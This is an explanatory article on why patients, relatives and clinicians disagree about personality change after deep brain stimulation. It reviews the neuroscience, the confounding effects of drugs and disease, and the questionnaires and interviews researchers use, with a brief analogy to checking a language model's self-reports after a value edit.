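# Conflicting reports of personality change after brain interventions, from patients, families and clinicians

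## Deep brain stimulation and the people who report on its effects

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver continuous electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. Neurologists offer it mostly to people with Parkinson's disease whose tremor, stiffness and slowness no longer respond well enough to drugs. Some relatives (here, any family member, carer or close friend who reports on the patient) say that the operation also changed the patient's personality. They may report, for example, that a man has started booking expensive holidays without asking his wife, or has stopped doing anything around the house. The patient may say he is the same as ever, and the clinicians may agree with either. Who is right depends partly on medical facts, because stimulation is only one of several things that can change a patient's behaviour in the year after surgery.

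### Parkinson's disease and its drugs

Parkinson's disease is an incurable brain disorder that worsens over time. The brain cells that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement, among other things, gradually die, and symptoms appear as dopamine levels fall. Doctors often diagnose the disease after age 60, though about 4% of patients receive the diagnosis before 50, according to the Parkinson's Foundation's *About Parkinson's Disease*. *The Burden of Parkinson's Disease Based on the GBD 2021*, an analysis of worldwide health data, estimates that about 11.8 million people were living with the disease in 2021.

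Parkinson's disease affects much more than movement. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) give estimates that 30 to 40% of patients have depression or anxiety and 17 to 70% have apathy, a loss of initiative and interest. Many patients also develop dementia, according to the World Health Organization's *Parkinson disease* (2023). Researchers have also linked the diagnosis to a typical temperament that is cautious, industrious and little drawn to novelty.

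The drugs can have the opposite effect. Levodopa, the standard medicine, raises dopamine levels in the brain, and dopamine agonists imitate dopamine's action. Both can make people more impulsive and keener on rewards. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) report in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* that up to about a quarter of medicated patients develop an impulse control disorder, such as pathological gambling or compulsive shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Patients often live with the combined effects of disease and drugs for a long time before they see a surgeon. In the American trial that Ostrem, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed up in *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation*, patients had already had the diagnosis for about eleven years on average. A relative who compares the patient after surgery with "how he used to be" may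 therefore be remembering him from shortly before the operation or from before he became ill, when his personality could have been rather different.

After roughly five years on drugs, many patients find that doses wear off early and symptoms return, or that the drugs cause involuntary movements. DBS then becomes an option. The operation is elective, as Mellace, Mameli and colleagues (2025) stress in *Triple perspective*, and patients have time to weigh the possible gains against the possible losses.

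### What the electrodes do

The surgeon usually places one lead in each side of the brain. Each lead has several electrical contacts near its tip, and a cable under the skin connects it to a pulse generator, which typically sits in the chest. The generator delivers more than 100 pulses a second at a few milliamperes. Clinicians choose which contacts to use and set the strength, length and rate of the pulses. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at the University Hospital in Cologne, where programming starts at 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 millionths of a second. Older operations for Parkinson's permanently destroyed a small piece of tissue. With deep brain stimulation, the clinician can change the settings, the patient can switch the device off, and a surgeon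 can remove it.

The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small structure deep in the brain. Stimulating it relieves most of the main movement symptoms and lets patients take less medication. Surgeons sometimes prefer another site, such as the inner part of the globus pallidus for patients prone to involuntary movements, or part of the thalamus for patients whose main complaint is tremor.

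The STN lies on a loop of nerve connections that serves movement. The loop runs from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, through deep structures called the basal ganglia to the thalamus and back to the cortex. Wilt and colleagues describe parallel loops, one for planning and self-control and two for emotion and inhibition, and current meant for the movement loop can spread to them. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) divides the STN itself along similar lines, into an upper outer zone for movement, an associative zone for cognition, and a lower inner zone with strong links to the limbic system, the network for emotion and motivation. In the Cologne patients, leads that stayed on the standard settings lay a median of 1.5 millimetres from the centre of the movement zone, compared with 1.9 millimetres for leads that needed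 other settings.

Even well-placed stimulation probably affects behaviour, because the STN helps restrain hasty action. In the standard model of decision-making that Herz and colleagues use to explain this, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then acts. A higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate. When the evidence conflicts, signals from the cortex to the STN raise the threshold, delaying action. Stimulation interferes with this delay. In one experiment, patients judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right while the stimulator switched on and off in short bursts. Without stimulation, they slowed down for the harder displays. A burst between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared eliminated this slowing, but bursts at other times did not.

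An August 2026 study of 19 patients, *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, links this loss of restraint to the same circuit as the benefit. The patients had to respond to one signal and hold still at another. With the stimulator on, they reacted faster but also responded more often when they should have held still. Both changes were associated with stimulation of the fibres between the STN and a part of the cortex that helps to start movements. If both effects do depend on the same circuit, careful programming may reduce the hastiness but is unlikely to eliminate it.

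Hastiness of this kind differs from a gambling habit. Herz and colleagues attribute impulse control disorders mainly to the dopamine drugs, which alter how patients weigh rewards against costs. These disorders mostly improve after surgery, presumably because patients then take less of the drugs. So when a relative says that a patient has become "impulsive", it matters whether she means that he jumps out of his chair despite poor balance or that he has emptied the savings account.

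Stimulation can also lift mood, sometimes within minutes. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to the clinic because his tremor had worsened. He was calm and said little before the clinicians raised the voltage on the right side and added a lower contact on the left. Fifteen minutes after the change, he was agitated and talkative, clapped loudly, and kicked and walked backwards during a gait test. He could not contain his laughter, yet he denied feeling euphoric and had no insight into his impulsivity. Lower voltages helped while he was in the clinic, but the impulsive behaviour continued after he went home, and he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. The behaviour stopped after a local neurologist changed the settings again.

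Two weeks later the team reproduced the episode on video. This time the man said he felt ecstatic, though he had denied the change on the earlier occasion under much the same settings. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower scores mean a better mood, fell from 43 to −4, but his rating of his own excitement rose only from 3 or 4 out of 10 to 5. Coutinho and colleagues estimate that such episodes occur in roughly 4 to 15% of patients after STN stimulation for Parkinson's.

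### What else changes after surgery

Clinicians adjust the stimulation for about a year after the operation. In Cologne, they switch the stimulator on five to seven days after surgery, and staff at a rehabilitation centre then raise the strength gradually over several weeks. The team tests the contacts again at three months and reviews the settings at six and twelve months. Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues looked back at 145 patients and found that 59% were on the basic settings at three months but only 26% at a year. Most patients could also adjust the strength themselves, within limits, using a handheld control. A remark that somebody "changed after the DBS" may therefore refer to any of several patterns of stimulation.

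Meanwhile, patients' drug doses fall, often steeply. Doctors express a patient's combined medicines as a levodopa-equivalent dose, the amount of levodopa that would have a comparable effect. The Cologne patients averaged 1,105 milligrams a day before surgery, and three months afterwards the median was 520. In the American trial, the STN group's dose fell from 1,283 milligrams to 829 at two years and 778 at ten. Five randomised trials give a better estimate of how much of this reduction is due to the operation, because they compared DBS with continued drug treatment. According to the figures in *How Does Deep Brain Stimulation Change the Course of Parkinson's Disease?*, the dose fell by an average of 37% relative to the comparison groups, ranging from 21% to 66%.

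Cutting medication that much can change a person by itself. The dying dopamine cells include some that supply the brain's circuits for motivation and reward, so a patient who moves well on less medication may still lack the drive it gave. A 2019 review, *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, describes apathy and an inability to feel pleasure that can develop slowly after doctors withdraw the drugs. The effects of the electrodes and of the missing drugs may also appear at different times. Pomes and colleagues found elevated mood mainly in the early period, and apathy and depression more often later. How much each cause contributes to any change is disputed.

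The disease continues to progress after surgery. Ostrem and colleagues found that after ten years, tremor and stiffness were still better than before the operation, but thinking and everyday functioning were worse. Patients had scored about 138 out of 144 on a dementia scale before surgery. Ten years later, 10 of the 28 people still in the STN group scored below 100. The decline was probably greater among the trial's patients as a whole, because those who joined the long follow-up had been younger and healthier at the outset.

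Home life changes too. A patient who can dress, cook and go out alone again needs less help, and a partner who has spent years caring for them has to find another role, which can be a relief or a shock. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (2023), a review by Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues of nine interview studies with 117 relatives, quotes one partner's complaint that the patient, docile while he was ill, now "wants to live the life of a young man". The remark describes a real change in conduct, but the explanation could equally well be that his illness had held him back for a decade.

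### What each witness can see

Only the patient has direct access to his own feelings. Nobody else can observe a temptation to gamble that he resists, or an emotional flatness that he hides behind good manners. But he has to judge himself with a brain that is ill and under stimulation, so his account may be unreliable, as the case of the man who laughed helplessly while denying euphoria suggests.

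Relatives see what the patient does every day, and often knew the patient before the illness began. Families commonly give many hours of care a day. The relatives in Cavallieri and colleagues' review noticed behaviour that no hospital visit would reveal. One man woke his partner by scrubbing the skirting boards, and another rang people to announce that he would collect them in ten minutes. But relatives can only infer what such behaviour feels like to the patient, and they are not neutral observers, since they live with the consequences.

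Clinicians have seen many other patients and know what the disease usually does by itself. They can also change the stimulation settings and watch what happens, which patients and families cannot do as systematically. But they see the patient briefly, with months between visits, and beyond an examination and rating scales they depend on what people tell them. One relative recalled that the neurologist asked about changes in behaviour at every appointment, and that the answer was always no. The relative did not understand the purpose of the question until the patient began acting on every idea that came into his head.

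These reports have practical consequences, first of all for consent. Wilt and colleagues want clinical teams to ask patients before surgery what they expect to happen to their personality, and to compare the answers with the evidence. If relatives are right about a change and nobody mentions the possibility, patients consent without knowing the risk. But repeating a mistaken report may lead some patients to turn down an operation that would have given them several more good hours a day.

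After surgery, clinicians use reports from patients and relatives to guide how they program the stimulator. A clinician who accepts a patient's denial will probably leave the settings as they are, even if switching to a different contact would end the problem within minutes. Acting on a relative's mistaken report can also cause harm, because weaker stimulation may let the tremor return, and a higher dose of dopamine drugs may revive an old gambling problem.

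Families also need help themselves. Many relatives in Cavallieri and colleagues' review felt unprepared, and one had not known that changing the settings could stop alarming behaviour. Another worried about the couple's bank account because the patient gambled by telephone and regarded this as his own business. Cavallieri and colleagues want professionals to inform partners properly and involve them in decisions about care. That is sensible even where the cause of a change remains unclear, because families have to deal with the debts whether the stimulation, the drugs or the disease led to them.

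The question of whom to believe also arises with artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on selected examples, which changes those numbers and so changes how the model responds. A value edit is fine-tuning, or another change to a model, that is meant to alter what the model favours or how it treats people, such as making it flatter its users less. Afterwards the developer can ask the model about its character and measure its behaviour on set tasks. If the two results conflict, the developer is in much the same position as a neurologist who has heard a husband and wife give opposite answers.

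## What a report of personality change claims

A wife who tells the neurologist that her husband "has changed" is usually making several claims at once. She means that he is different from how he was at some earlier time, though she may not say when, and that the difference is in his character rather than a passing mood. She probably thinks the change is for the worse, or she would not have raised it, and since she is telling a neurologist, she may well blame the brain operation. If her husband rejects any one of these claims, he will seem to deny them all, even if he accepts the rest.

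The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Bank statements can show whether he spends more than before, but not whether the stimulator is the reason, because his drug doses fell during the same months. They are also irrelevant to whether a retired man ought to spend his savings.

### Traits, moods and changed circumstances

Wilt and colleagues define personality as a person's characteristic and relatively stable patterns of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire across time and situations. A change of personality therefore has to last and appear in more than one setting. If a man snaps at his wife for a fortnight while his doctors adjust his tablets, his personality has not changed by this definition. It probably has if he has been short with her, his colleagues and the neighbours for a year, and was never like that before.

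The same review sorts personality into three layers. The most basic consists of broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The second consists of goals, values and social attitudes, which depend more on a person's roles and situation. The third is the story people tell themselves about how their past, present and future fit together. A patient and a relative can talk about different layers without noticing. Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, interviewed 19 patients and 17 relatives in Switzerland. One woman said she had not become a different person but was not the same either. She was much more anxious, and she compared the operation to a birth, an experience that set her apart from people who had not been through it. Her family could notice the anxiety, but only she could say what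 the operation meant in her life.

A temporary mood can look like a change of character. After the operation, one of the Swiss patients began to greet his grown-up child with hugs and compliments, which he had never done before. He also bought an expensive watch, booked big holidays without consulting his wife and wanted to write a book. His child called this a personality change "for a short period of time" and also a manic phase. By Wilt and colleagues' definition, it was a manic phase but not a personality change, because the behaviour passed.

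The boundary is less clear when a state persists. The definition gives no minimum duration, and Wilt and colleagues concede that many psychiatric conditions cannot be cleanly separated from personality. They set aside depression and impulse control disorders largely because working out which of them involve personality would have been too much for one review. A wife whose husband has been apathetic for two years has little reason to care whether his apathy counts as a personality change, but researchers counting such changes have to decide, and their totals will depend on the decision.

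People can also behave differently because their circumstances have changed. In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had DBS for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which involves intrusive thoughts and repeated acts, such as washing or checking, that the person feels driven to perform. One woman said that she had not changed as a person. Her general anxiety was somewhat lower, so she had managed to go to her sister-in-law's birthday party. Her family saw new behaviour, but she had still hated the party. A man whose compulsions had filled his days for decades also said that he was the same person, although his existence had become very different.

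Some writers on DBS attribute trouble after surgery to a failure to adjust to being well. The idea comes from epilepsy surgery, where it is called the burden of normality. Thomson (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, doubts that it fits Parkinson's disease, because DBS leaves many of the symptoms in place. One patient in the study was tired of hearing "you're looking well" from people who could not see how the rest of the patient's body felt.

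Psychiatrists have an even narrower concept. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, includes a diagnosis called secondary personality change. CISMeF's *Secondary personality change* requires a persistent disturbance that departs from the patient's previous characteristic personality pattern. A clinician must also judge, from the history, an examination or laboratory findings, that a physical health condition directly caused it. The diagnosis does not apply if delirium or another mental disorder explains the symptoms, or if they are a psychological reaction to serious illness, such as withdrawing from other people after a frightening diagnosis. PsychDB's *Personality Change Due to Another Medical Condition* describes a similar diagnosis in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, and lists apathy, suspiciousness, outbursts of rage and poor impulse control as common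 signs.

To make these diagnoses, a clinician must judge that the change is harmful and that it has a particular cause. A patient who has become warmer and more talkative would not qualify, even if the change were large and permanent. A man who has become domineering only because he can walk again and no longer needs his wife's help would not qualify either. So a clinician can decline to make the diagnosis without contradicting a relative who says the patient has changed.

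### When partners agree that something changed

For *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (2015), Lewis, Maier and colleagues interviewed Parkinson's patients and their relatives before and after surgery. More relatives than patients reported a change in personality, but in one couple both partners reported one. The patient said he enjoyed life more, while his partner said he overestimated himself.

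A researcher who recorded only whether each partner reported a change would count this couple as agreeing, but they disagree about whether the change is good. Both descriptions could easily be true, since someone who feels more cheerful and confident may also take on more than he can manage. He is the better judge of whether he enjoys life. But "overestimates himself" is partly a factual claim, because it implies that he believes he can do things he cannot. If he said he was fit to drive at night, for instance, an assessor could ride with him and check. A disagreement over whether a change is good can therefore include a factual question that someone could test.

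De Haan and colleagues describe a similar couple in more detail. A man they call Adrian developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for 45 to 50 years. By his own estimate, DBS removed about 95% of his compulsions. He felt totally changed, more open and spontaneous, and enjoyed going to parties and dinners with his wife. She was glad he suffered less but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and told friends at length about the latest DBS research without asking much about their own lives. She was often embarrassed and had become less keen to go out with him. When the couple tried other stimulation settings, the compulsions returned immediately.

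Adrian and his wife agree that he has changed a great deal and that he talks to more people. He describes his behavior as spontaneous, while she considers it inappropriate, and they could not use a brain scan to determine which word is right. She also reports that he does not notice when he is annoying people, a claim about his perception that friends who were present could support or dispute.

Whether a patient likes a change is also separate from whether she regards it as her own. Another of de Haan and colleagues' patients, whom they call Janet, had started to speak her mind and had lost friends as a result. She was less interested in other people and disliked this in herself. Yet she thought this was closer to who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Another woman's sex drive rose so sharply that it was as if someone else were standing next to her. Her therapist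 changed the settings, and she felt like herself again. A clinician who asked both women only whether they were happy with the change would get similar answers, though the second woman had a much stronger reason to want new settings.

Partners may also agree on what has changed but disagree about the cause. Thomson recruited 11 patients with Parkinson's disease in and around Melbourne, each with a relative, and interviewed patient and relative separately before surgery. Nine patients had follow-up interviews about nine months after surgery. One said that he lost his temper more than he used to. He blamed the stimulation because the change had been abrupt, whereas new effects of his Parkinson's usually took six months to appear. His relative had noticed the same change and said that he used to be very placid. But she knew another placid man with Parkinson's who had also become easily exasperated,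 and thought that the disease might be responsible. The timing of a change and a comparison with another patient are both reasonable evidence about its cause, but neither is enough to establish it.

Besides the drugs and the disease, the Melbourne pairs mentioned frustration with remaining symptoms, and other illnesses and operations. Some thought stimulation had acted indirectly, by relieving symptoms or by causing new problems with speech or balance. When the two members of a pair drew different conclusions, the patient was more often the one who blamed the stimulation. This differs from the familiar picture of a worried relative who blames the device and a patient who defends it, but nine patients are too few to show what is typical.

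### Changed since when?

Many of the apparent contradictions arise because people compare the patient with different points in the past. A talkative, sociable man develops Parkinson's at 55. By 62 he has become withdrawn and anxious, and he has DBS. A year later he is talkative and sociable again. His wife might correctly report that he has changed since the operation, while he correctly reports that he has hardly changed since he was 54.

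Several of Thomson's patients described this return to an "old self", and their relatives saw it too. One relative said the patient used to worry a lot and be really down, and now laughed at corny jokes again. Another patient's colleagues and friends said it was great to see the old version of the patient back. One patient, who lost the implant to an infection, said that with it they had been "the old me rather than what we've got now". Everyone who described this return had done well on DBS, so it may be rarer among patients whose movement improved little.

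Some relatives had also felt estranged before the surgery. One of them told Thomson before the operation that the patient was not the man she had married, referring to his impulse control disorders. If the interviews had started after the operation, her remark would have looked like evidence against DBS. In a pair whose relationship had already suffered from these disorders, the relative said at follow-up that the patient's behaviour was neither better nor worse. Chacón Gámez and colleagues heard similar accounts of change during the illness. One woman felt that she had gone from friendly to "almost toxic", and dated this to when she could no longer walk.

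Relatives differ in which baselines they can use. The relatives in Thomson's study had known the patients for 29 to 51 years, and no patient had been diagnosed with Parkinson's more than 12 years earlier, so every relative had known the patient for many years before the diagnosis. OCD often begins in childhood or adolescence, and many partners of people with the disorder have never known them without it. Adrian's wife compares him with the man she married, who already had OCD. Adrian compares himself with the man he would have become without OCD. As support, he cites his resemblance to his father, whose habits he and others have noticed in him. Neither he nor his wife can check this comparison, because nobody ever met that man.

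Brothers and sisters may remember further back. One of de Haan and colleagues' patients had a sister six years older who told him she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy again. Nine of the 18 patients also compared themselves with their own memories of how they had been before the disorder began. De Haan and colleagues warn that even a clear memory of someone's personality before the illness is an imperfect standard, since decades of illness change anyone. A man of 60 whose compulsions have gone is unlikely to regain the personality he had at 12, and it would be odd to say he had changed for the worse for that reason.

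Wilt and colleagues' definition does not specify which period to use as the baseline. The obvious baseline for judging the effect of surgery is the patient shortly beforehand, but the years before the illness may matter more when judging whether he has become a stranger to his family. A clinician can ask about both periods, provided she asks about them separately.

### From disagreement to lost insight

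When a relative reports a change and the patient denies it, it is tempting to conclude that the patient cannot see what has happened to him. Researchers have considered this explanation too. As de Haan and colleagues recount, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) suggested in *Personality changes after deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* that patients may perceive less of their own behavioural change, after relatives reported a loss of forethought that the patients did not. Spelled out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

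1. The patient and the relative are answering the same question.
2. Their answers differ by more than ordinary error in such reports would produce.
3. The relative's answer is accurate.
4. The patient is therefore mistaken.
5. He is mistaken because his insight is impaired.

The examples so far suggest that the two people may be answering different questions. The most direct evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues, who asked their patients whether they had "changed as a person". Thirteen of the 18 felt they had become more themselves. Some expressed this by answering yes, they were a completely different person now, and others by answering no, this was who they had been all along. Another four said they had not changed, and one woman felt less herself overall.

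De Haan and colleagues think that people understood the question in two ways. Some thought of their values and outlook, which had mostly stayed the same, while others thought of how they behaved with other people, which had often changed a lot. One man used both meanings in the same interview. He said he had not changed, but also that he had to get used to himself, because he now accepted invitations on the spot and then wondered whether that was really him. Chacón Gámez and colleagues chose the phrase "changed as a person" for their interviews because they expected people to understand it more uniformly than "personality" or "identity". The OCD interviews suggest that people understand the phrase less uniformly than the researchers expected.

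Relatives have the same difficulty. One relative in Thomson's study said first that DBS had not changed the patient's personality, then that he had become a little more assertive, and finally that you might call this a slight personality change. Since one person can give both answers in a single reply, it means little when a husband and wife give different answers.

According to de Haan and colleagues, the interviewers in the study by Lewis and colleagues asked whether DBS had changed the patient's personality, accepted only yes or no, and apparently put further questions only to those who said yes. A patient who answered no might have meant that nothing was different, that he was happier without being a different person, that he was back to normal, or that the disease was to blame and not the device. His wife could have said yes while agreeing with him on every detail. People who said no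 had little chance to explain, so it is unclear from the answers how many of the mismatched couples were like this.

When Thomson's patients and relatives described particular changes, such as irritability or low confidence, their accounts were mostly consistent. That suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement in yes-or-no studies comes from asking too general a question. Some of the disagreement is real, though. In three cases, Thomson judged that the patient had limited insight into behaviour that the relative had noticed. One was a brief episode related to stimulation, and the other two involved progressive cognitive decline. In these cases, the patient and relative do seem to have been answering the same question.

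Each remaining step needs its own evidence. Any two people will describe the same person somewhat differently, so researchers need to know how much patients' and relatives' descriptions usually differ, including before surgery. To show that a relative's description is accurate, they need evidence from another source. Thomson's three cases lack this evidence, because the judgement that the patients had limited insight rests on what their relatives said. That judgement is plausible, especially for the two patients with cognitive decline, but it cannot show that the relatives were right.

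A patient may know that he has changed and still give the wrong answer. One relative told Thomson that the patient had behaved erratically for a time after surgery. This frightened her, but the patient had apparently enjoyed it so much that its end felt like withdrawal from drugs. He did not mention it in his own interview. Thomson leaves open whether he had forgotten it, had never recognised it as strange, or was ashamed of it. Only the second would be a failure of insight. Even that would not necessarily be impaired self-awareness (a reduced ability, caused by brain disease or injury, to notice one's own deficits or changes), because healthy people also overlook changes in themselves.

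Patients can also regain insight. Another of Thomson's patients wanted to buy unneeded heaters and apparently saw nothing odd in this at the time, but found the idea ridiculous after talking it over with the relative. An interviewer would have recorded a disagreement between the two during the episode and agreement a few months later.

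## The questionnaires, scales and interviews

Researchers can avoid some of these misunderstandings by asking about particular characteristics instead of "personality". Most studies of DBS patients have done this with questionnaires. Psychologists wrote some to describe healthy people and others to record the effects of a stroke or head injury, and a patient and partner could easily agree on one questionnaire and contradict each other on another.

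### Inventories of ordinary traits

A trait inventory is a list of short statements that a person rates by how well each one fits. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "is talkative" and "worries a lot", with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eight measure extraversion, eight neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable moods), nine agreeableness, nine conscientiousness and ten openness to new ideas and experiences. Researchers add up the answers for each trait. A relative can complete the same form about the patient, so researchers can compare the two accounts item by item.

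The NEO inventories cover the same five traits. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, used a version with 60 statements and software that converts each total into a T-score, where 50 is the average of a reference group and ten points are one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A T-score of 35 for extraversion means that somebody is clearly more reserved than most, but it doesn't show whether he was always like that.

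DBS researchers have used questionnaires based on the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger's theory of personality more often than Big Five questionnaires, which Wilt and colleagues found somewhat surprising given how popular the Big Five are elsewhere. Cloninger's Temperament and Character Inventory has four scales for temperament and three for character. Pham and colleagues gave the 125-item version to patients in Oslo. One of its scales, Novelty Seeking, combines curiosity, impulsiveness, extravagance and disorderliness. If a patient became more impulsive but less curious, the two changes could cancel out in the total score.

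Broad inventories can also make an important change look trivial. Suppose a man scores 33 for conscientiousness on the Big Five Inventory, where totals range from 9 to 45. He then stops finishing what he starts, and his answer to the statement about following through on plans drops by two points. His total falls only to 31, but for his wife the change may mean that he no longer pays the bills.

Long questionnaires are hard for ill people to complete. Nine of Pham and colleagues' 40 patients left more than a fifth of the Temperament and Character Inventory blank at one of the two sessions, so the analysis covered only the other 31. If the most tired or confused patients skipped the most questions, the results come from the fitter ones.

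Patients may also want to make a good impression. Pham and colleagues checked for this with the Lie scale of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which consists of 21 yes-or-no questions about small faults that nearly everybody has. A person who denies them all is probably presenting himself too favourably. If the patients who denied being nervous or moody had also scored high on this scale, the team would have suspected a general effort to look good, but they found no such pattern before or after surgery. The scale cannot detect a patient who sincerely but mistakenly believes that he is as considerate as ever.

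### Questionnaires about impulsiveness

The UPPS scale divides impulsiveness into four parts. Urgency is a tendency to act rashly when upset. Lack of premeditation means acting without thinking about the consequences, and lack of perseverance means failing to stay with a dull or difficult task. Sensation seeking is a taste for exciting and possibly dangerous activities. Respondents rate 45 statements from 1 to 4. Pham and colleagues also had relatives rate the patients on this scale, but they introduced it partway through the study, so only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both before and after surgery.

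The Barratt Impulsiveness Scale has 30 statements, such as "I do things without thinking", and patients rate how often each one applies to them. Studies often report only the total score, which could be the same for a patient who interrupts people and one who makes reckless investments.

Neither scale is designed to detect gambling or compulsive shopping. Clinicians use a separate questionnaire, the QUIP-RS, for these behaviours. According to Arten and Hamdan, it has 28 questions about gambling, shopping, eating, sexual behaviour, hobbies and aimless repetitive activity. Patients answer each from 0 ("never") to 4 ("very often"), for a maximum score of 112. Because patients fill it in themselves, a man who hides his gambling losses from his wife can also hide them from the researcher. No questionnaire captures the very brief loss of hesitation that Herz and colleagues measured with moving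 dots, since nobody notices a delay of a few tenths of a second in their own decisions.

### Scales built for brain damage

The Iowa Scales of Personality Change are filled in by people who know the patient well. Each page of the form covers one characteristic and begins with a brief definition, so that they all have the same thing in mind. Barrash (2024), in *Iowa Scales of Personality Change*, tells them to give two ratings, "before" for the patient's typical behaviour in the years before the neurological condition began, and "now" for the past several months.

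The scales cover 26 characteristics, including impatience, poor judgement, apathy, insensitivity and dependency. *Personality Changes After Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Brezovar, Pažek and colleagues, 2022) explains the ratings, which run from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 means the person functions very well in this respect, 3 is average, 5 means the characteristic is a problem, and 7 means the problem is severe. Most of the characteristics fall into five groups: planning and judgement, social behaviour, motivation, irritability and distress.

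Some papers, including *Dimensions of personality disturbance after focal brain damage* (2011), give the number of characteristics as 30. The difference is probably due to four control scales on the University of Iowa's score sheet (2024), which cover vanity, frugality, manipulativeness and hard-driving "type A" behaviour. Brain damage presumably affects these traits less, so a relative who also reports a sharp deterioration in them may be exaggerating throughout. The scorer can also mark a form as questionable or invalid if the relative seems to have exaggerated or played down the problems.

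Under the same sheet's rule for individual patients, a characteristic counts as an acquired disturbance only if its rating has risen by at least 2 points and is now 4 or more. A man whose impatience rating rises from 1 to 3 has changed a good deal, but he does not meet the criterion because he has gone from unusually patient to average.

One of the 26 characteristics is lack of insight, which makes sense on a form for relatives. But Brezovar and colleagues also gave the scales to patients, who had to rate how far they failed to see their own faults.

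The Frontal Systems Behavior Scale is narrower, with 46 items on apathy, disinhibition and trouble with planning and organising, which are typical effects of damage to the front of the brain. It has separate forms for the patient and the family, which allows a direct comparison. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the instruments available at the time, warn that people's expectations of the operation may influence their answers.

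The items on such scales come from problems that clinicians have already seen. *Brain Injury Personality Scale* (Obonsawin, 2012) describes a starting pool of 112 items about reported consequences of brain injury, drawn from the research literature, rehabilitation staff and their clients, and existing scales for schizophrenia. This is a sensible way to find known kinds of harm, but it leaves little room for changes that are neither good nor bad. A quiet man who starts talking to strangers might score as socially inappropriate on a scale of this kind and as more extraverted on the Big Five Inventory, even if the wife who fills in the form has not decided whether she minds the change.

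The choice of instrument may explain some contradictory results. Ineichen and colleagues contrast two studies by Houeto and colleagues. The earlier one used the Iowa scales and found that about a third of patients had improved, a third had worsened and a third had stayed the same. The later one used a revised Temperament and Character Inventory, which patients complete themselves, and found no change in traits. The studies differed in both the questionnaire and who answered it, so it is impossible to tell which explains the conflicting results.

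### Interviews and characteristics the patient chose

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher starts from prepared questions but lets people answer in their own words and asks about whatever comes up. The team then sorts the answers into themes. Interviews can reveal changes that no scale covers. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients*, found that some patients whose symptom scores had hardly changed described their lives as much more liveable, to the point of no longer being suicidal. Others had better scores but still felt highly disabled.

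Sorting interviews takes so long that samples stay small, and Wilt and colleagues point out that researchers tend to find themes that fit the theory they prefer. Patients and researchers can also understand the same word differently, in interviews as well as on forms, though an interviewer can ask what the patient means. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) gives the example of a patient who takes "autonomy" to mean independence while the researcher means self-determination.

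Who is present at an interview also matters. Houeto and colleagues used the Social Adjustment Scale, a 44-item interview about work, family and leisure that takes place with the spouse present. Some patients will be more honest with their spouse there, but a wife may not want to bring up her husband's temper in front of him. Thomson interviewed patients and relatives separately, which suits a study of disagreement better.

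A newer method combines the interview with a numerical scale. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) explain that they first ask patients to describe their personality in their own words, then to name their most important characteristics. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked candidates for surgery which three characteristics they most feared losing. Patients often named traits such as humour, friendliness and optimism. Before surgery and again six and twelve months later, the patient and a relative each rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics. They used visual analogue scales, on which a person marks a point on a line between two extremes.

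Merner and colleagues objected that earlier studies had mostly looked for pathology and had often relied on memory. Their method avoids both problems, and each patient's score concerns something the patient cares about. Patients' average ratings at six and twelve months were also strongly correlated (0.83). But the method can easily miss a new problem. Suppose a man fears losing his humour, kindness and memory. After surgery he keeps all three but starts gambling every night. His ratings may stay the same or even rise, and the form would not record the gambling.

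| Instrument | Who answers | Items and scoring | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | Patient, relative or both | 44 statements, rated 1–5; five trait totals | Narrow but serious changes, such as gambling |
| NEO (short revised form) | Usually the patient; relatives can rate too | 60 statements on a five-point scale; T-scores for five traits | The same, and whether a score is new for this person, if there is no earlier rating |
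| Temperament and Character Inventory | Patient | 125 items in the short version; seven scales | Opposite changes within one scale |
| UPPS | Patient; relatives can rate too | 45 statements, rated 1–4; four kinds of impulsiveness | Traits other than impulsiveness |
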